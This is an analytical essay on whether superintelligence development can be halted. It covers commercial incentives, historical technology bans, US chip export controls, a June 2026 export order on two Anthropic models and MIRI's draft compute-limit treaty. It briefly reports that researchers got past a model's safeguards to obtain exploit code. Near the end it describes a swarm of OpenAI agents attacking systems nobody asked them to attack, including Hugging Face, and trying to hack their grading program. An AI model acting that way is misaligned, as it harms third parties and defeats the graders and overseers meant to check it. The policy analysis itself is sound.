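AI companies have enormous sums at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that stopped on its own would lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and would not prevent superintelligence if those rivals carried on.

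Amodei made a similar point in a January 2026 essay. According to Quartz's summary, the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down, however great the risks. He called the coming period a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) agrees that an emerging technology "bends toward money", but he points out that regulations help determine where the money is. Investors pay for a training run in the hope of selling the resulting model. If the law forbade companies to train or sell it, investors would have a good reason to put their money elsewhere. So profit can explain why companies don't stop voluntarily, but it doesn't show that they would break a law that told them to stop.

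A halt would also leave a lot of valuable AI in place. Genewein and colleagues think that today's models could automate much cognitive work as they get cheaper, even without further breakthroughs. Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that refuses to adopt AI will quickly fall behind, but a country could adopt existing AI everywhere and still refuse to build something far more capable.

The harder problem is getting such a law passed. Investors who invested expecting ever better models would lose money and fight it. Borretti thinks AI companies have little political power to resist regulation. That looks doubtful given Basu's account of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signing a one-page agreement at the White House that left them largely to police themselves.

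Other people object to a halt because of what humanity would lose. Barnett and colleagues hope that full automation will bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented.

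Borretti replies that people wouldn't receive the benefits, because they would lose control of a superintelligent economy and perhaps not survive it. That will persuade only those who already expect superintelligence to end badly. A more widely acceptable reply is that people could still get the cures after a delay, but never after a catastrophe. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

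### Open-weight models and secret projects

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download them and run the models privately. Once people have copied an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. Even if a halt closed every AI company tomorrow, people could keep tuning the published models and connecting them to better software.

Running them would get cheaper too. Genewein and colleagues calculate that computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years if costs fell fourfold a year. If a published model became good at AI research, a small group could run many copies of it and continue the research that the companies had stopped, perhaps without anyone noticing. A government could do the same on a larger scale after signing an agreement to stop, and its rivals would suspect it of doing so even if it weren't.

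But publishing a model's weights spreads only the abilities it already has. Reaching superintelligence from there would take large improvements, which so far have required a lot of hardware and people with rare skills. Borretti notes that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward, and contrasts this with an older picture in which a lone genius discovers the right algorithm and builds a superintelligence in a basement. To show how scarce the people are, Drago cites a researcher who refused a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which reportedly had to add another $500 million.

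But both kinds of scarcity may be temporary. Lower costs would let smaller groups do the experiments, and AI that could choose research problems as well as run experiments would reduce the need for star researchers. The danger from secret projects therefore grows with how long a halt lasts and how capable the best open-weight model is when the halt begins. A government that wanted the option of stopping later would have a reason to care which models developers publish now.

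### Could not, will not or should not

These arguments support different senses of "unstoppable", and each depends on a condition that people can dispute or try to change.

| Argument | What it supports | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever can be invented will be | Nobody could stop it for ever | Research never effectively ceases |
| Falling cost | Nobody could stop it for long | Chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt |
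| Open weights and secrecy | Nobody could stop everyone | A small or hidden group can improve on published models |
| Rivalry | Nobody will stop it | Each side expects the other to race, or thinks the danger is small |
| Money and demand | Nobody will stop it | The law leaves the profits in place |
| Lost benefits | Nobody should stop it | Superintelligence would probably turn out well |

The arguments about what people could do all get stronger over time. They give us good reason to doubt that a halt would last for centuries, but little reason to think that governments couldn't impose one next year. The main obstacle to an early halt is that the people with the power to order one don't want to, largely because of rivalry and money.

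Writers who move between these senses can make their case look stronger than it is. Barnett and colleagues argue first that full automation is inevitable and then that it is desirable. If it were inevitable, its desirability would not affect whether to prevent it. The second claim matters only if people have some control over what happens, or at least when.

### Who benefits from calling it inevitable?

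Several critics think that predictions of unstoppable superintelligence serve the people who make them. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls them "politics masked as predictions". He argues that when the heads of AI companies warn of an approaching superintelligence, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and a few people making the decisions. Meanwhile, governments pay less attention to harm that AI is already doing, for example by monitoring warehouse workers' every movement.

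Karpf, who insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. The company has told investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion, and Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals for slowing down would benefit Anthropic. Drago finds a similar motive at Mechanize, which is trying to recruit scarce engineers and has an interest in convincing them that somebody will do the work anyway. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable".

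People can have a selfish motive for saying something true, so none of this shows that superintelligence can be stopped. AI companies also don't always say what would suit them best on this theory. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But the critics are right that a prediction from an interested party needs independent support.

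Borretti offers some evidence against inevitability that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, asking, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" Only the United States and China are in the race, and Borretti counts just two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. That count leaves out Google, but even a generous list would be short. Far more countries once seemed likely to build nuclear weapons, including Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia. An activity that depends on so few organisations, so much money and such specialised equipment seems unlikely to be unstoppable, at least until falling costs let many more groups take part.

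Predictions of a race can also help cause one. In the game with a shared loss of 2, two governments that would both prefer to hold could end up racing just because each had heard that the other was bound to race.

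## Have societies halted valuable or powerful technologies before?

People who think superintelligence can be stopped often point to technologies that societies have given up. Researchers have collected many such examples, but the way they chose the cases makes it hard to say how often restraint succeeds.

### Where the lists come from

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists about ten fields where she guesses that safety or ethical concerns have made progress much slower than it could have been. They include nuclear power, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

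AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, later looked for more cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, according to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has results for only three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists about a dozen plausible cases the group has not investigated.

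The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has the longest list of technologies that societies may have halted, with about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more analysis. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

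These researchers looked for cases of restraint, so they collected few cases where it failed. Maas thinks his list may be too short, because abandoned projects leave few records and people later assume they would never have worked. But some of his cases may not be restraint. He says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine, though the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave cars a short range.

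In *The Futility of Prohibition*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly reports finding about 40 large-scale prohibitions of a technology in the past thousand years. He concludes that bans only postpone a technology and that they are getting shorter. His chart can't support the second conclusion, because it includes only bans that had ended and leaves out those still in force, such as the ban on biological weapons. The chart seems to date from 2006, so a ban that began in 1996 could appear on it only if it had lasted ten years or less, while one that began in 1706 could have lasted three centuries. Recent bans would therefore look short even if bans were lasting as long as ever.

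### Most countries never built the bomb

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he was describing what might happen without one. Today there are nine nuclear powers, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026).

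Nuclear weapons are also the one case with a rough count of failures. Maas estimates that states began or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes. If that includes the nine successful ones, between 22 and 29 programmes, or 71% to 76%, left their country without a bomb. Some never got beyond discussion. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and dismantling them around 1990.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all but five members promised not to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their reactors and fuel plants. Cheating is hard because making bomb fuel normally requires a large industrial plant, but Iraq hid an enrichment programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many countries that agreed not to build the bomb had a partial substitute in a promise from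 the United States or the Soviet Union to defend them.

The treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but it didn't stop the countries that already had them from building more. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025. An earlier attempt to stop every country from having nuclear weapons had failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the US would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' lesson for AI that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A freeze on AI today would have the same problem, since the United States is ahead.

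### Test bans and small explosions

Later in 1963, Kennedy got part of the test ban he wanted, when a treaty outlawed nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space. Hall notes in *30 years later* (2026) that the nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons.

A treaty banning all nuclear explosions followed in 1996, and testing has since almost stopped, after more than 2,000 explosions. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has 188 signatures but isn't legally in force, because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Countries that had already tested many weapons gave up less than it seems, because they could maintain their weapons using old test data and computer simulations.

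The worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests may miss very small ones, and inspectors can't visit a suspicious site at short notice until the test ban treaty is in force. The US government accuses China of a tiny test in June 2020, but the Arms Control Association says the seismic data are inconclusive. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that China and Russia deny testing and that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume. A dispute over an event that nobody can identify might therefore end thirty years of restraint. Better detection would help, and the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada in September 2026 to improve it (NNSA, 2026).

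### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the nuclear treaties by banning a whole class of weapons for every member. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. It gave up little, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

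The programme was easier to hide than an enrichment plant because the same fermentation tanks can produce vaccines or anthrax. The convention also defines what it forbids largely by purpose and allows members to keep small amounts of dangerous germs for defensive research, so an inspector who found such a laboratory would still have had to work out what it was for. The convention seems to have halted biological weapons work in many countries, but it did not halt the largest programme in the world.

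### Biologists who held back

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which prohibited the most dangerous experiments. The US government adopted its own rules in 1976 for the research it funded, then gradually relaxed them as no harm appeared. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

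Asilomar briefly delayed the research and then limited it. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and most depended on the same public funders and journals, so a scientist who ignored the moratorium would have found it hard to publish the results. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so few companies stood to lose money.

Societies have come closer to halting the editing of future children's genes. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the DNA of twin girls when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The world found out largely because He Jiankui wanted it to, and a clinic that wanted to keep such work secret might have succeeded. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease also have an alternative to gene editing, since doctors can test their embryos and implant a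 healthy one.

Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the thirty years since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Karpf writes in *The myth of technological inevitability* that the technology magazine WIRED presented cloned people as the future after Dolly's birth. In 1997 it published an essay by Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, who called fear of clones "just another form of racism". In 2005 the United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning with 84 countries in favour, though Morrison (2025) notes that it wasn't binding. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetic changes to humans even without an explicit agreement, although she thinks these could make a country more competitive.

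### Chemicals that left a trace

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and present in nearly every refrigerator when scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began to phase them out. Manufacturers developed substitutes, poorer countries got more time and financial help, and members of the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Production eventually fell close to zero.

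Anyone with a chemical plant could break the ban, and in 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one of the banned gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Air measurements led them to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The researchers could detect the emissions without permission to enter a factory because the gas drifted to their instruments.

### When fear raises the price

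Italy turned away from nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided in 2011, after Fukushima, to shut its reactors. No treaty required either decision, and France kept building reactors. Borretti overstates in *On Inevitability* when he calls nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere. A country that gives it up can burn coal or gas instead. AI Impacts estimates the losses from such decisions at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

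AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that regulators are cautious partly because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong and give them little credit for approving something that goes well. In the United States, safety oversight made building a reactor about ten times as expensive. This also slowed the technology itself. The cost of building something usually falls with experience, roughly as

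cost = a · x^(−b)

where x is the number built so far and a and b are constants. Suppose that each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%. Going from 10 reactors to 80 would take three doublings and almost halve the price. A country that stopped at 20 would get only the first 20% off, and its reactors would be less able to compete with other sources of power.

A small research community held back geoengineering for about three decades, though AI Impacts values the field at trillions of dollars a year. Scientists proposed it in 1974, but few would study it until 2006, when a prominent researcher, the editor of a climate journal, broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

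### How AI compares

| Technology | Gain to whoever goes ahead | Visibility of the work | Who could do it | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Large military gain, little profit | Fuel plants are large, though Iraq hid its programme | Dozens of states | Clear: a bomb |
| Biological weapons | Small for most states | Poor: vaccine plants look similar | Many states | Depends on purpose |
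| Edited babies | Small so far | Poor: a clinic is enough | Many laboratories | Clear: a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
| CFCs | Moderate once substitutes existed | Good: the gas shows up in the air | Many chemical firms | Clear: listed chemicals |
| Nuclear power | Large, but spread across society | Nobody can hide a reactor | Dozens of countries | Clear: a reactor |
| Frontier AI | Very large, and much of it goes to the developer | Data centres are large, but their purpose is hard to see | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Disputed |

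The most promising feature of AI for a halt seems to be that fewer actors can develop it than can develop any other technology in the table. Its main physical input is also easy to track for now, and *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. But AI training may be harder to recognise than a reactor under construction. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

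Defining the forbidden work is harder still. According to the Arms Control Association, the five oldest nuclear powers agree that the test ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, which is a physical criterion. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and permit work on particular applications, such as medicine. Applying that rule would require predicting what each line of research might lead to. The Biological Weapons Convention also depends on this kind of judgement, which the Soviet Union exploited. The draft also includes some more concrete targets, such as the design of more efficient AI chips.

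AI's commercial value is the biggest obstacle to halting it. Maas finds that countries and companies have given up technologies more readily when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from every intermediate model, several of them compete, and more than a billion people use their products. AI Impacts observes that AI is past the early stage when a taboo among scientists could hold it back, because many people have already built careers on it. Restricting sales might also slow AI less than it slowed nuclear power, since a company can use a new model privately to help build the next one.

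A halt to superintelligence might also have to succeed completely. AI Impacts points out that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so that two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, whereas a single powerful AI might threaten everybody. Suppose that n projects are each 75% likely to give up, about the rate for nuclear weapons programmes, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them give up is

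0.75^n

or 24% for five projects and 6% for ten. Real projects don't decide independently. If most of them are racing because the others are, an agreement could stop them together, and the chance would be much higher than the formula gives. But a record of 75%, impressive for nuclear weapons, would be a failure if one uncontrolled superintelligence were enough for a catastrophe.

### Has anyone given up something this valuable?

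Sceptics reply that these cases are weak evidence because the technologies were easy to give up. Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to last only where a technology has a good substitute or is slow to bring benefits. They discount nuclear power because there are other sources of electricity. Human cloning is closer to a counterexample, but they think a country would need decades or centuries to gain much from it, so one generation of restraint doesn't show that it will last.

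Barnett and colleagues' examples are bans that failed. Catholic monarchs couldn't censor the printing press well enough to stop Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. In all three cases, people could copy and move the restricted technology cheaply. The same is true of a published AI model. A frontier training run is more like a uranium enrichment plant, which is expensive, stationary and full of equipment that few companies make.

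Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons, which have no real equivalent, as the test, and they stress that many countries built them anyway. Yet far more countries considered the bomb than have it. A sceptic can answer that most of those that considered it but don't have it could rely on an ally's, and that the strongest powers kept their own. That answer holds up well against all the cases here, since none of them shows every leading power giving up, for decades, a technology it believed would give it a quick and decisive advantage.

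Geoengineering is a partial exception on value. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. A country that received only 2% of the lowest benefit would gain $20 billion, twice the highest cost, so the fact that the gains are spread across the world can't fully explain why nobody has done it. But most of the gains are decades away, which fits the sceptics' point about speed. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

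People do not always develop a valuable technology as soon as they can. According to Maas, weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould killing bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If neglect can delay such a useful drug by eleven years without any ban, a deliberate policy backed by the main governments could plausibly delay superintelligence by at least as long.

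Grace also questions whether superintelligence is a valuable technology at all. She argues that if it would probably destroy whoever built it, it has no value to them, and economic pressure gives them no reason to build it. The sceptics' rule wouldn't apply, because it covers only technologies that benefit the people who adopt them. Grace concedes that decision-makers might be wrong about the danger, or might expect to enjoy the gains before the harm arrived. How well past restraint predicts what governments would do about superintelligence therefore depends a good deal on whether they believe it would benefit or endanger them.

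## By what means could superintelligence be halted, and how have the attempts fared?

A government that wanted to stop superintelligence from being built could cut off the supply of chips, order companies not to train or release certain models, or join other governments in a ban. Companies could also agree to hold back. Governments, companies and campaigners have tried or proposed all of these, but nobody has yet halted the development of more capable AI. Most attempts aimed only to slow it down or keep it from a rival.

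| Means | Who has to agree | What has come of it | Legally binding so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | The United States and a few chip-making countries | Chinese developers expect delays | Yes, on suppliers |
| Orders to a company | One government | Two models left the market for 19 days | Yes, on one company |
| A treaty | At least the United States and China | Drafts and a public statement | No |
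| Voluntary restraint | Every leading company | A signed accord and some outside evaluators | No |

### Cutting off the chips

AI chips are the easiest part of the industry to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest details. If a few governments agreed, they could stop the supply to everyone, whether or not the AI companies consented. The United States could do a lot of this alone, because its export law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

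It has used that power against China since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients. Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips rented them in data centres abroad. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

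Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears buyers may pass them on, but it exempts many American-owned buyers.

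Computing power becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit is

12,000,000 / (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

for all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Linked data centres count as one. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more, so a share of 760 would be little help to a company trying to keep up with them.

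Early reports suggest the rule could slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, usually takes six months between major releases and would need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the rule could delay it until 2027. This evidence is thin because the rule was only a week old and the forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened.

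Chips also only partly explain Z.AI's delay. Chinese developers have often trained their models on answers from stronger American ones. This technique, called distillation, takes much less computing power than developing the same skills from scratch. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) warned that it could undercut the chip controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder, and one of The Business Times' sources partly blames their safeguards for the delay of GLM-5.5. Chinese companies now face both the chip controls and these safeguards, a prospect that The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes as grim.

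Even a severe slowdown would not halt progress. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind the frontier and progresses at half speed from now on. It would reach the level of today's best American models in a year instead of six months. If American progress had continued at the same pace, the company would then be a year behind.

The shortage also gives developers a reason to find methods that need fewer chips. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model with a new design that the company says lets it match models three or four times its size.

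The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace the Chinese companies that can no longer rent their chips. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7% in less than a month, to $7.19 an hour. If American companies take up the spare capacity, the rule will shift computing power from Chinese companies to American ones and leave the total about the same.

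That is consistent with what BIS says it wants, which is to protect national security while promoting the use of American technology around the world. To halt superintelligence, governments would have to treat American developers as the United States now treats Chinese ones. Even then the effect would be slow, because chips already in data centres would keep working. A company that normally trains a model for three months could train it for a year and use four times as much computing power without buying more chips. A long embargo would also give China more reason to build its own chip industry.

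By 3 December, Congress was considering tightening the controls on China in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

### Nineteen days in June

Chips are heavy and come from a few factories, but a trained model is a file that someone can send abroad in seconds. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that governments can therefore control chips but not models. The November rule partly fits this view because it removed an unenforced category of export controls on model weights. But in June 2026, the US government had briefly controlled two models very effectively.

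Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

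The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including one from Moonshot, could do the same. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

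The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

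This episode refutes the simplest version of the claim that nobody could stop an AI company. One department used an existing law to take two of the world's most advanced models off the market almost at once. Anthropic, their developer, obeyed the order even though it had valuable customers and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

But the order controlled who could use finished models, and Anthropic's account mentions no ban on training the next one. The company kept its chips and its models' weights. Cody reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a long-lasting order that also covered unreleased models might slow research considerably, though American staff could continue it.

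The order also applied to only one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and Cody argues that the controls therefore did little for security while giving OpenAI an advantage. The US government could send the same letter to every American developer, but it couldn't make a Chinese company withdraw a model, and it couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### A licence in all but name

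The order still influenced other American developers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. The administration approved a wider release in early July.

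The Center for American Progress, a think tank that campaigns for more regulation, calls this a licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It points out that Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The order provided for a voluntary review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft had allowed 90 days for the review, and that Trump cut it to 30 after industry objected.

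Such a review is a weak form of pacing. It can delay a release by a month, but the developer can use the model privately in the meantime, including for research on its successor. The government had also still not published its framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so the public could not check which models it covered.

A real halt would probably need a new law. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House used export controls in June because there was no AI safety law to use. Export law covers what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas.

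The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September would halt superintelligence, while the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government more limited powers over advanced models. Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress. Garekar describes Congress as divided and without firm plans, so a legal halt looks very unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind.

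The June order named two products, so it didn't have to define a category to ban. A general law does, and governments have found it hard to write general rules for software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement with more than 40 members, added controls on "intrusion software". The definition also covered tools that honest security testers use, and Cody recounts that the Commerce Department withdrew its version of the rule after the testers objected.

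### A treaty with a limit on training

A law in one country can't stop developers in another, so most people who want a halt want an international agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

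The statement is short, binds nobody and has no plan for enforcement. It does show that people who agree on little else can support a ban, which is useful to a politician who wants to propose one. In an earlier letter, which the institute organised in March 2023, signatories had asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none of the leading companies did.

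Campaigners have also drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies the draft on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

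MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Further training of an existing model has a stricter limit of 10²³ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the general limit, so these limits would impose a strict halt. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train another model on the scale of GPT-4.

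To enforce the limits, members would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a typical training run gets about 40% of that. Sixteen of them would therefore need

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

to reach the limit, or about five years. The 760 chips that a data centre can provide to Chinese customers without a licence under the US rule could do it in 38 days. The two thresholds differ so much because the US rule is meant to keep China behind and MIRI's draft is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level.

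Someone could still break the treaty by secretly linking small groups of chips. A hundred linked groups of 16 chips would reach the limit in 18 days. Inspectors would need to track chips after they left the factory, including the millions that companies had bought before the treaty began.

Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit on computation. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then in less than three years the 10²⁴ operations allowed by the draft treaty would be enough to match GPT-4, which is why the draft also restricts research. Scher, who helped write the draft, acknowledges in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that compliance would be hard to verify.

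Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to detect. A model learning to write software spends much of its training attempting tasks, which is also what it does for paying customers. An inspector who could see only how busy the chips were might not be able to tell training from customer use. Monitoring would have to cover what the chips were computing, and companies and governments would resist that for fear of losing their secrets.

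The United States and China would have to agree first, and then the countries that make chips. The draft treaty also provides for action against a country that tries to build superintelligence anyway, from sanctions to force in extreme cases. The threat of such measures might deter a small country, but nobody could use them against the United States or China without risking a war, so the treaty would last only as long as both wanted it to.

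No government seems to have proposed a treaty like this, and MIRI's researchers accept that the political will doesn't yet exist. They published one version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, they say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. They offer the text as an example and expect that governments would divide its contents among several treaties.

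### Companies that ask to slow down

While campaigners were drafting treaties, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a milder request. In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter is good evidence that worry about speed has spread well beyond the industry's critics, but it left the signatories' employers free to carry on as before.

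Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI. One was AI's growing role in building its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading their performance. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

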